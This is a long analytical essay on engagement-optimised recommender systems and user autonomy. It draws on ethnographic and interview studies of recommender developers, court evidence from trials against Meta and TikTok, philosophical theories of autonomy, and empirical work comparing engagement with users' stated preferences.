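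Ringo, a music recommender from 1994, was for enthusiasts, who did a good deal of work to build a profile and used its suggestions alongside record shops, radio and friends. Seaver said on Reimagining the Internet that even ten years before the interview, designers did not expect listeners to get everything through a recommender. Many of the designers' ideas about what they were doing for people come from that earlier time. An occasional suggestion that a user can ignore raises few worries about her freedom, but the same good intentions protect her less when nearly everything on the screen is a suggestion.

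The developers usually justified their work by pointing to information overload. Seaver is sceptical, because a catalogue of 40 million songs overwhelms only people who feel they ought to get through it, and others can treat it as a library. He calls overload a myth in the anthropologist's sense, a story about the world that people use to make sense of their work, whether or not it is true. The story is convenient for a company whose product is the remedy, but it has some basis, since plenty of people want new music and have no energy to look for it.

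What developers know about listeners also depends on what their systems record. A streaming company must track which songs it sends so that it can deliver the files and pay the rights holders. It therefore has a complete record of plays but almost no record of whether anybody was listening. At Whisper and most of the other companies Seaver visited, user researchers worked mainly on questions like where to put the buttons. Engineers had the authority to say what users were like because they read the logs. As Seaver remembers it, the attitude was that there was no need to ask people questions when you could see what they had done.

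The engineers could not tell from logs whether a playlist was any good, so they judged by ear. After changing the playlist software, an engineer would do a "sniff test" by typing in a favourite artist and seeing whether the results made sense. Seaver guesses that they ran a hundred of these for every test with a user. The sniff test works only with music the engineer already knows, so the tastes of a small group of enthusiasts influenced software meant for everybody.

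Seaver uses "trap" to mean something closer to herding than to a jail. In a passage that Pleasants quotes, he compares developers to reindeer herders, who want to keep and multiply their animals and who build an environment that both limits and supports them. The developers described themselves more gently, as gardeners or park rangers. Critics often say that such language lets engineers disown what they have made, as if data simply grew. Seaver instead takes it to mean that developers, like gardeners, know they can change things but will also be surprised by the results. Unlike gardeners, who decide what to grow, engineers at Whisper or Willow may not have been free to choose the goal.

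Huang (2024), in a review titled *Nick Seaver, Computing Taste*, objects that the book does not separate the views of chief executives from those of engineers and product managers, or look closely at who holds power within a firm. The book's pseudonyms make this gap harder to fill, because nobody can compare Mike's account with Willow's records.

Music may also be a misleading case. A song can play while the listener cooks or works, so an extra hour of listening need not take an hour from anything else, and a developer can want her hooked without much guilt. Short video requires her to watch and scroll. The fieldwork is also old, and Seaver said on Reimagining the Internet that he was very confident about how engineers worked in 2014 but did not know how they work now.

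### Studies outside music

The sociologist Dan Kotliar did ethnographic research at three Israeli data-analytics companies that design what he calls choice-inducing algorithms, which are explicitly meant to affect people's choices. In his summary of the work (Kotliar, 2019, *Conference Report*), he says that the beliefs and habits of the people who build and use these algorithms shape how the algorithms function and even their ethics. When a shopper picks something from a list, many choices by other people have preceded hers. Kotliar also argues that these systems turn people into choosers, by constantly giving them something to choose, more than they push them towards any particular option.

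With Willow's endless radio, as in the other case, the company decides when a choice will come up and what the options will be, even though the radio's appeal is that the listener need not choose at all. Kotliar draws an argument about a kind of technology from a few firms in one country, and does not establish how often their staff thought in these terms.

*Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews from April and May 2021 with ten people who worked on recommendation at one large Chinese platform for local services, such as restaurants and travel, and twenty people who used platforms of that kind. Six of the ten practitioners were algorithm engineers, two were product managers and two were software architects. The practitioners said they first tested a new model on past data, where the main measure was how reliably it ranked things a user had liked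 above things she had not. If it passed, they tested it on live users and judged it by click and purchase rates. One engineer's reason was that "we need to generate actual business value".

These practitioners cared about more than clicks, but they tended to explain their other values by their effect on retention. An engineer wanted varied recommendations because users will leave if everything looks alike. A product manager wanted fairness because unfairness lowers retention. Another engineer valued trust because it determines whether people stay. Like Mike, they had found a way of caring about users that the company could also measure, and they need not have been cynical about it. A project that helped users without improving retention would probably be harder to get approved.

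The practitioners agreed that novelty mattered, but they had no good way of measuring it, so they postponed direct work on it. Many of the users were bored. One said that personalisation "traps me in a boring circle", and another that it led her to eat only what she had already eaten. To make the system more transparent, the company had added short explanations to its recommendations, such as "delicious and hygienic", but several users either had never noticed them or found them useless.

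Chen, Piao and colleagues considered studying autonomy and controllability as values but dropped both because participants said little about them. This is some evidence against the idea that users feel robbed of their autonomy, at least when they are ordering dinner. But one participant said he didn't care how the system worked because the stakes were low, and few people would say the stakes are low when a teenager spends nights on a video app. People can also object to losing autonomy without using the word. The complaint about being stuck in a circle is arguably about autonomy, and so is several users' suspicion that merchants had paid for their places in the list.

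None of these studies was designed to find out who sets the goals. The best indirect evidence is in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* by Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), who interviewed eleven machine-learning practitioners at seven companies over three weeks in 2022. Each company served more than a billion customers a year. The interviews were about fairness, for example whether a system treats groups of users or sellers equally, but they also covered how practitioners work in general.

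All eleven engineers spent more than half their time building and checking models, and none spent more than 10% on fairness. Most were neutral about whether that should change. One wanted more time for fairness but understood the company's view that improving the "important" metrics has more impact. Another said the harms at a previous employer had not been bad enough to give anyone an incentive to do more. Every company had a fairness team, but it usually joined a project only after the model had gone live. Most of the engineers said they could decide for themselves whether to act on its advice, but they stopped when the legal team said no.

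So these engineers had a good deal of freedom over methods but took the main metrics as given. Management judged their projects by those metrics, and advice that might lower them was optional unless a lawyer gave it. Yan and colleagues point out that people who agree to an interview about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, which would make the 10% figure, if anything, too high. They interviewed only technical staff, so their study leaves out the managers who chose the important metrics, as Seaver's mostly does. The largest sample in this line of work is in *Contextualizing the ethics of algorithms*, for which Avnoon, Kotliar and Rivnai-Bahir interviewed 60 Israeli data scientists about how they justify their work, but that study covers all of data science, not just recommenders.

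### What executives wrote and what they said in court

Interviewees choose what to tell a researcher, whereas litigation can reveal documents that staff wrote for each other and make executives answer questions about them. Most of this evidence concerns Meta, and much of it comes from the trial in Los Angeles in early 2026 that ended in the verdict against Meta and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child.

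The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set a goal of raising the time people spent by 12% the following year. Zuckerberg replied that the company no longer has goals for time spent, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said things were different from some time in 2017, Fortune (2026) reports. He also objected to the word "addictive", saying that people sometimes use it colloquially but that it describes neither what the company is trying to do nor how he thinks the products work.

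In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company only ever wanted people to spend more time on it.

The teams then had to turn "meaningful" into a ranking score, which they did by giving more weight to comments, reshares and emoji reactions, which are also forms of engagement. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal papers in which Facebook's own researchers warned that the new formula was rewarding angry and divisive posts. The papers also indicated that the company had been worried about a fall in posting and commenting, so its motives were probably mixed. The announced goal was about what people got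 out of the service, but the score counted what they did there, as Willow's did.

Meta also continued to track minutes. Lanier showed the jury later documents with "milestones" for daily use of Instagram that rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to the Daily Journal. That is a 15% increase over three years, compared with the 12% Zuckerberg had wanted in one year. Lanier contrasted these documents with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that he does not give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend on the app. Reuters' *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that he denied misleading Congress when he testified in 2024.

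The 2015 email doesn't settle that dispute, because a company can drop a goal in nine years. The milestones are harder for him to explain, but they could be either forecasts that the finance department uses to plan for servers and advertising, or targets that a team must reach to succeed. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee, told Tech Policy Press that the company often framed its growth goals as maximising engagement, time spent and the number of times a day people opened the app. She was in a position to know, but she is not a neutral witness because she is suing Meta over other matters.

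Zuckerberg explained the goal by calling time spent a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable. Mike reasoned the same way, but Zuckerberg has far more power over the goal. He may well be sincere. Time spent is a fairly safe proxy when a company only monitors it, because it then rises mainly when the product has improved. Once teams work to raise it, they will also find changes that raise it by making the product harder to stop using, and it becomes a worse guide to value.

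Another exhibit shows how much depends on the interpretation. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes a Meta document from 2020 according to which 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. If retention measures satisfaction, then those children were Facebook's happiest customers. If it partly measures how hard people find it to stop, they were the ones most in need of protection. (They were also below Instagram's minimum age, which is 13. Shown goals for increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, Zuckerberg said that he did not remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.)

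Some exhibits contain more lurid remarks by staff. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* quotes insiders who thought the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) takes its title from a chat between Meta employees. These remarks show that some staff shared the critics' worries and put them more strongly than most critics do. But they are poor evidence of what the company had decided to do, because people exaggerate and joke with colleagues.

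TikTok's internal documents are closer to a record of decisions. In October 2024 a faulty redaction in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky exposed passages about a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after a set time, usually an hour. The tool appeared to give users more control, but in TikTok's own test it reduced average daily use only from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The company released it anyway, and measured its success partly by whether it improved public trust in TikTok through press coverage. A project manager had written that the goal was not to reduce time spent.

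TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. Meta has said much the same about the material plaintiffs use against it. Quartz reports that Zuckerberg also told the jury in Los Angeles that these were complicated decisions and that it was unsurprising that people had disagreed about them. The companies have a point, because plaintiffs' lawyers search an enormous archive for the worst sentences, and a healthy company where staff feel free to object will produce more of them than one where everybody keeps quiet.

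The objection works well against the chats, where one employee's opinion may be outweighed by many others that were not published. It does little against the 2015 email, because the chief executive asked for 12% more time whatever the context. The measured effect of TikTok's prompt is also hard to dismiss, unless a later version did better. More documents may come out, as state attorneys general took Meta to trial in August 2026 over claims that it misled the public about risks to children (Revell, 2026, *Meta heads to trial over alleged social media addiction, risks to children*). The most useful would probably be records of the reviews where managers decided whether to launch a change that raised time spent but lowered users' own ratings of the service.

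## What does a person need in order to choose autonomously?

The woman with the short-video app meant to watch for five minutes and stayed for fifty. Whether she chose autonomously to stay depends on what autonomous choice requires. Staff emails about the company's intentions can't settle the question, because a company can try to hook its users and fail, or hook them while meaning only to please them. Philosophers have several accounts of autonomous choice, which lead to different verdicts about her.

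Most philosophers who write about autonomy distinguish it from freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), by the philosopher John Christman, describes freedom as the ability to act without constraint. Autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the act are the person's own. A woman who spends all evening on an app is free if nothing stops her from closing it, but she is autonomous only if her desire to keep using it is her own. Christman sorts the usual requirements for autonomy into competence, which covers clear thinking and self-control, and authenticity, which means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense hers. Much of the disagreement is about what makes a desire hers.

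### Endorsing a desire

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their desires. If a person wants to watch another video, that is a first-order desire, and if she wishes she didn't want to, that is a second-order one. If she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. On his account, her will is free when she can have the will she wants (Pomona College lecture notes).

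Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict has a craving and a desire to resist it, and he sides with the desire to resist. When he takes the drug anyway, the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt held that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whatever he thought of it, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will.

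If at 10:45 the woman wishes she didn't want another video but swipes anyway, she resembles the unwilling addict and fails Frankfurt's test. If she is pleased to be someone who unwinds this way, she passes, even if she could not have stopped. If she never considers whether she wants to have this desire, she is a wanton for the evening, as Frankfurt thought ordinary adults sometimes are. He was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

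Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view of autonomy itself. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he discusses Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when the Sirens' song makes him beg for release. The ropes take away his freedom but serve his autonomy, because he does not want to act on the desire the song will give him. A user who sets a screen-time limit at noon and resents it that night is in much the same position.

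By 1988 Dworkin no longer thought autonomy required people to endorse their desires, partly because critics had pointed out that people don't approve of many traits that are plainly their own. He required only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. A woman who keeps watching videos late at night and never thinks of going to bed can meet that requirement, provided she could have thought of it. The interface matters a good deal here, because autoplay and infinite scroll may weaken her capacity to ask the question. They may instead only leave it unused, and philosophy alone can't determine which.

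Both versions face a regress. If an outside influence can give someone a desire, it can also give her approval of that desire. The woman may be glad to unwind with her phone because the app has shown her a hundred people who do the same. Checking her approval would take a third-order desire, which would need checking too. Frankfurt replied that a wholehearted commitment ends the regress, and accepted that the causes of the commitment don't matter. On that view, a user could be as autonomous as anyone else even if an app had trained her to love it.

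### How the desire came about

Christman thinks that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how it developed. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposed that a desire is her own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. When she makes that judgement, she must be minimally rational, not deceiving herself, and able to reflect without interference. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he reworked the idea in terms of alienation. A desire is not her own if, once she understood how it arose, she would feel that it had no place in a life story she could accept.

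Suppose the woman had no interest in chairs until last month, and somebody now explains to her where the interest came from. The system showed her a chair video because people with similar histories had watched it, and when she replayed it, the system scored similar videos higher. She watched longest when she was tired, so the system began sending her notifications late in the evening. She might be content to have found a hobby this way, much as other people find one through a neighbour. Or she might feel manipulated. In that case the habit fails Christman's test, although it passed Frankfurt's while she was happy with it.

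Christman's test is hypothetical, which makes it easier for her to pass than Frankfurt's in one respect. She need not have reflected on anything that night, as long as she would not have objected if she had. But a hypothetical test is also hard to apply. Few users know how their feeds work, and their reaction on finding out may depend on whether they are told the feed "learned what you like" or "exploited your tiredness". Christman also concedes in his encyclopedia entry that it is unclear whether looking at a person's history avoids the regress, since whatever distorted her desires might also distort her view of her past.

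### Options and other people

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires three things: the necessary mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on, and can decide only such things as when to eat and which ear to scratch. He also described a woman on a small island who has to spend every moment escaping from a fierce animal. Both make choices all day, but neither leads an autonomous life, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all about survival.

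Raz thought the variety of a person's options mattered more than their number, so millions of short videos may add less to those options than they seem to. The woman's more important options are sleeping, reading, using a different kind of feed, and leaving the service without losing much. She appears to have most of them. A fifteen-year-old whose classmates make all their plans on one app may not, even if she enjoys using it.

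Relational theorists treat social conditions as central to autonomy. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, starts from the fact that people develop and exercise autonomy among other people, so these conditions can support or damage it. Mackenzie later divided autonomy into having opportunities, having the inner skills of self-government, and regarding oneself as entitled to decide. A user could have the first two and still lack the third, for instance if she has come to feel that she owes her friends a reply to everything they post.

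Stoljar argued for a stronger claim, that a preference based on oppressive norms may not be autonomous however carefully someone has reflected on it. A preference for chair restoration videos raises no such worry, but a user who endorses hours of dieting videos could pass Frankfurt's test and fail Stoljar's because of the ideas about women's bodies behind her preference. Christman objects that such requirements threaten to reserve "autonomous" for ways of life the theorist finds acceptable. This objection is serious in a dispute about recommenders, where defenders already suspect critics of disliking what people watch.

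### Autonomy as a feeling

Psychologists have tried to measure autonomy. Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, treats it as a basic psychological need alongside competence and relatedness (feeling connected to others). In this theory, people act autonomously when they feel that they are acting willingly and endorse what they are doing, rather than responding to pressure. Watching a video because you enjoy it is autonomous, while opening Snapchat because you would feel guilty about breaking a streak is controlled, even though the pressure comes from within.

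*Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) proposes using this tradition to evaluate feeds. Varshney points out that engineers have mathematical definitions of fairness and privacy but none of respect for autonomy. As a starting point, he suggests the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a questionnaire on how far people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how easily others control them. The questionnaire measures a fairly stable personal trait, but he argues that averaging scores over many users would make it a measure of the technology. Developers could then train recommenders on this human feedback, as they do with language models.

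The proposal would require a company to give random groups different feeds and compare their scores later. A low average among an app's users would not show that the app had lowered it, because people who are easily controlled may also use some apps more. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, also distinguish the sense of being autonomous, which is fallible, from autonomy itself. A system trained to raise questionnaire scores might make users feel in charge without giving them more control, which is the same problem as using time spent as a proxy. Varshney's article is a position paper and contains no measurements of any feed.

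### Five versions of one evening

The table applies four of these accounts to different versions of the woman's fifty minutes.

| What happened | Frankfurt | Christman | Raz | Self-determination theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 10:15 she decides that the chairs are worth a late night | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| She wishes she could stop, and keeps swiping | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Doubtful, if she lacks the self-control to stop | Not autonomous |
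| She never asks herself whether to stop | Not autonomous | Autonomous, if she would not object on reflection | Autonomous, unless the app manipulated her | Autonomous, if she felt willing |
| She is glad of the habit but would disown it if she knew how it formed | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Depends on whether the app manipulated her | Autonomous |
| She is glad of the habit, but leaving would cut her off from her friends | Autonomous | Autonomous | Doubtful | Autonomous |

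In every version the company could record the same swipes, the same replay and the same fifty minutes. Engagement data cannot tell these evenings apart, however much of it there is, so a test of autonomy needs other evidence. The accounts suggest four conditions to look for:

1. Her use of the service matches her reflective preference, meaning what she would endorse wanting after thinking about it.
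2. The service does not influence her by manipulation.
3. Her wants did not form in a way that she would reject if she understood it.
4. She has real options and can act on them.

Few theorists would insist on all four requirements. Frankfurt would require little more than that a choice match the person's reflective preferences, and the requirement of real options comes mainly from Raz and the relational theorists. But evidence can bear on each requirement. Researchers can ask people which visits they were later glad they made, or look at the limits people set for themselves in advance. They can also randomly assign people to different feeds, compare what the groups come to want, and then explain the experiment and ask whether the participants mind. Manipulation is harder to check because philosophers dispute its definition.

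An option must make a difference in practice to count as real. TikTok's time prompt hardly reduced teenagers' viewing, which suggests that few of them were able to use the option it gave them. Some philosophers also tie autonomy to a person's responsiveness to reasons. On this view, someone who would put her phone down to answer the doorbell, but not because her alarm is set for six the next morning, has real but limited control over how she spends the evening.

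### Applying the accounts to recommenders

Krook and Blockx (2023), in *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement*, rely most directly on Frankfurt and Dworkin. They distinguish what engages people from what people want to want, and argue that recommenders may bypass these second-order desires by relying on passive, "voyeuristic" engagement. According to Lara and del Valle (2026), in *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, Krook and Blockx also argue that a profile built from past behaviour traps the user in the past. Krook and Blockx want apps to give people time and space to question their choices, and to let them update or reset their preferences whenever they like.

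The claim about the past needs some qualification, because a short-video app can respond quickly to a change in behaviour. The woman's feed turned to chairs within half an hour. But the app is less able to detect a change she is only considering. If she has been thinking for weeks that she would like to watch less and learn Italian, her swipes may not reflect this at all.

*AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy* (del Valle and Lara, 2023) takes a more practical approach. It divides autonomy into competence and authenticity and applies both to a hypothetical recommender using value sensitive design, a method for working out how to design a technology that respects a given value. Del Valle and Lara propose, among other things, that users should be able to read the profile a system holds on them and correct whatever they don't identify with. This would be difficult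 for many current systems, which group people by statistical patterns that don't match the categories people use to describe themselves. Lara and del Valle later give the example of a cluster of single fathers aged 43 who own cats and iPhones and have watched *The Matrix* three times.

The 2026 article proposes a chatbot that would question users about their preferences before recommending anything. In the sample dialogue, the chatbot infers that a user prefers philosophically rich films to easy entertainment. When he adds that he also likes action and visual effects, it points out the tension and asks him to rank the two. The article answers the charge of paternalism by noting that the chatbot never suggests what he ought to prefer. The chatbot has not been tested on users, and the article acknowledges that many people might choose an app that asks less of them.

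Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, think that endorsing one's motives and responding to reasons both matter. They describe three ways in which a recommender can do damage. It can manipulate or deceive, it can change how people see themselves by repeatedly treating them as members of some category, and it can narrow what they know and weaken their critical thinking. (Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026) also builds on Frankfurt in discussing authenticity.)

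Bonicalzi and colleagues also distinguish the conditions for being autonomous from the right to be treated as autonomous. Someone who has learned to ignore clickbait keeps her autonomy when she scrolls past a misleading headline, but the site that tried to trick her may still have violated her right. A company could therefore wrong its users with a design even if evidence showed that it had little effect on their behaviour and so hadn't reduced their autonomy.

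These writers reason from how recommenders generally work and from other people's experiments. They explain how a feed could fail to meet each condition, but they don't establish how often this happens.

### The case that recommenders support autonomy

Recommenders can also make people more autonomous. A catalogue of 40 million songs, at three minutes each, would take about 228 years to play. It may contain a song that a listener would love, but that doesn't help her if she can't find it. The philosopher John Danaher, whom *A Right to Constructive Optimization* cites, argues that recommenders can enhance agency by helping people choose among options without feeling overwhelmed. In Raz's terms, they can give people real options where they previously had options only in theory.

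Lara and del Valle present the case that recommenders are compatible with autonomy before arguing against it. The case is that a recommender saves time that people can spend on things they care about more, and that they can always decline what it suggests. In an interview study they cite, users reported that they never lost control and had more to choose from. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that people often know their own tastes poorly, so a system with a long record of someone's behaviour might sometimes show her what she likes more accurately than she could describe it.

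Much of this seems right, but it supports recommendation in general more than it supports making engagement the goal. A system that ranked songs by whether listeners were glad, a month later, to have heard them would also make the catalogue usable. Defenders can reply that no company has that information for 40 million songs, while companies have plenty of data on behaviour. That is a good reason to use behavioural data, but not to aim for more of the behaviour. The interface also affects how easily someone can decline a recommendation, and autoplay makes it harder.

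*A Right to Constructive Optimization* also objects on political grounds that a company that can alter people's choices without considering their interests or opinions holds arbitrary power over them, even while it treats them well. A user whose feed suits her today depends on the company continuing to choose ranking weights that suit her.

### Is the standard too demanding?

If an evening on a video app is not autonomous because it is unreflective, then little of ordinary life is autonomous, and the critics' objection is not specific to the app. People seldom reflect on why they like coffee, though upbringing and advertising helped shape the taste. They brush their teeth, take the usual route to work and watch whatever is on without reflecting on it either. A reader who stays up until two with a thriller also loses track of time, as the writer hoped she would.

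This objection is strong against anyone who requires reflection before each choice, but weaker against Dworkin and Christman. Dworkin requires only the capacity to reflect, and Christman asks how a person would judge if she did reflect, so the coffee drinker will usually pass both tests. Christman's encyclopedia entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, which any plausible theory must grant to most adults, from an ideal that perhaps nobody attains. Bonicalzi and colleagues likewise warn against an idealised standard, because psychological research suggests that circumstances influence everyone's choices, often without their noticing.

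Critics of recommenders also have a reason to keep the basic standard for autonomy low. Autonomy is part of what protects adults from having others run their lives, so declaring a billion users non-autonomous would invite others to choose for them. Critics can instead make the narrower claim that users lack autonomy over a particular activity. An addicted smoker is an autonomous person who lacks autonomy over smoking, and a user might similarly lack autonomy over one app late at night.

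The importance of a choice matters too. Laitinen and Sahlgren cite the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought that restricting religion is a serious matter but having to stop at red lights hardly counts. One late night spent looking at chairs is closer to the red light. But fifty minutes every night adds up to about 304 hours a year, enough to learn a fair amount of Italian. Few people would call that much time trivial if they had never decided to spend it that way.

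Comparing designs may also be more useful than asking whether the woman meets some threshold for autonomy. The thriller has a last page and does not adapt to its reader's behaviour. The app could have asked her at ten o'clock how long she meant to stay and reminded her when the time was up. If that would have made her more likely to do what she judged best, the actual design reduced her autonomy somewhat, even though she remained an autonomous adult.

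## Does engagement show what users want?

We can't tell from a log of swipes whether the woman's evening on the app matched her reflective preference. But a company that ranks by engagement only has to assume that people mostly watch what they would, on reflection, want to watch. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that if a person chooses something, she wants it. The alternative is to rely on stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked.

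### The case for trusting behaviour

Data on behaviour is far more plentiful than survey answers and harder to fake. Someone loses nothing by falsely claiming in a survey that she loves documentaries, but she has to give up an hour to watch one. Users who dislike a service can leave it, usually for a rival that is also free, yet billions of people come back every day. If a critic says that users shouldn't want what they keep choosing, it is fair to ask what entitles the critic to overrule them.

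There is also evidence that people value these services highly. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), cites estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also surveyed about 2,000 American adults. Most felt that their smartphone made their life better, while 19% felt that it made their life worse. About 42% did not want to change how much they used it.

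In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) mostly argue against the view that engagement shows what users want, but one of their results supports it. They prove that ranking by engagement gives users nearly as much value as any ranking could, provided that no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. The dispute is therefore largely about whether real feeds come close to meeting those conditions.

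### Potato chips and salad

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she is hoping that he will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he would probably have been right to refill it.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each video, the impulsive part reacts first. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", the video appeals to the impulsive part and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to continue. While she is still interested, each video is worth v on average to the reflective part, and after each video her interest lasts with probability q. Whatever else she could be doing is worth W per video.

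A session therefore has two phases. She is interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) videos, each of which gives her a net value of v − W. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until a video fails to appeal to her impulsive side. That takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

expected videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

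If she expects the net value to be negative, she does not open the app. The table shows what happens when v is 3 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Videos per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

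From the starting point, an engineer could nearly double session length either by finding videos that interest the user for longer or by finding videos that are harder to stop watching. An A/B test on session length would rate both changes equally, but the first raises the value the user gets from 20 to 38, while the second cuts it to 11. The last two rows show another familiar pattern, in which engagement climbs until the user suddenly quits and the company does not know why.

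A company that compares feeds by time spent can pick the one that is worse for the user. Suppose a user would otherwise be reading, which is worth 1 unit a minute to her. Feed A gives her 2 units a minute and keeps her for 10 minutes, so she gains (2 − 1) × 10 = 10 units compared with reading. Feed B gives her 0.5 units a minute and keeps her for 30 minutes, so she loses (1 − 0.5) × 30 = 15 units. The company will pick B because she spends longer on it.

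In the model, though, feed B can win only if the user doesn't foresee a net loss, because otherwise she wouldn't open it. She could easily miss the loss if the good part comes first. All 15 of feed B's units might arrive in the first five minutes, with nothing of value in the next 25. If she expects to leave after five minutes, she expects a net gain of 10, the same as from feed A.

Engagement can also be a misleading measure of what users want when they have no trouble stopping. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to sit through several long videos when one short video would have done. She keeps watching because she still needs the answer, and each extra minute makes the less useful videos look better in the data.

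The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it sees only how long they stay. So even a well-meaning or non-profit company could end up showing users content that keeps them there without making them happier.

The model can't show how common the problem is, because that depends on how moreish real content is. It also assumes that the reflective part's preferences are the user's actual ones. This is close to Frankfurt's view of the unwilling addict, and a defender of engagement could reject it. Perhaps the part of a user that enjoys the next video is as much her real self as the part that worries about the time.

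### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which a feed sorted by time would have shown. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

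Users slightly preferred Twitter's selection, rating its tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. (A standard deviation measures how much the ratings usually vary.) If ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet chosen by the algorithm would be rated higher than a chronological one about 52 times in 100. For tweets on political or social issues, however, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, so under the same assumption its tweet would be rated higher about 45 times in 100.

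Milli and colleagues point out that, according to Twitter's own experiments, people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking than with the chronological one. Yet users' own ratings favour the engagement-based ranking only slightly overall. This gives some support to the defence of such ranking, but the gain is small for a system that uses each user's history to choose what to show her.

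The political tweets probably scored badly because of which ones the algorithm selected. The tweets it chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan, more hostile to the other side, and left readers with a lower opinion of their political opponents. Since the chronological feed contained only accounts participants had chosen to follow, those choices alone cannot explain the difference.

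The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets she most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so she had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards her opponents. A feed based on what people say they want can therefore show a narrower range of views than an engagement-based one, and it isn't obviously better for anyone else.

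These results come from Twitter in early 2023, and the platform has since rewritten its ranking system. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Rating twenty tweets in a row is also tiring and unlike scrolling past them. The study is good evidence that behaviour and stated preference differed on Twitter at the time, but it doesn't establish which was the better guide to what users wanted.

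### Letting people limit themselves

The experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured what people did, so it largely avoids the objection that what people say, including their answers about tweets, is weak evidence of what they want. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. The participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, and the researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

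Randomly chosen participants could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override a limit they had reached. Using the feature was optional and unpaid, but 89% tried it, and 78% still had limits that restricted their app use in the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, people with access to the feature spent 22 minutes a day, or 16%, less on the six kinds of app. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

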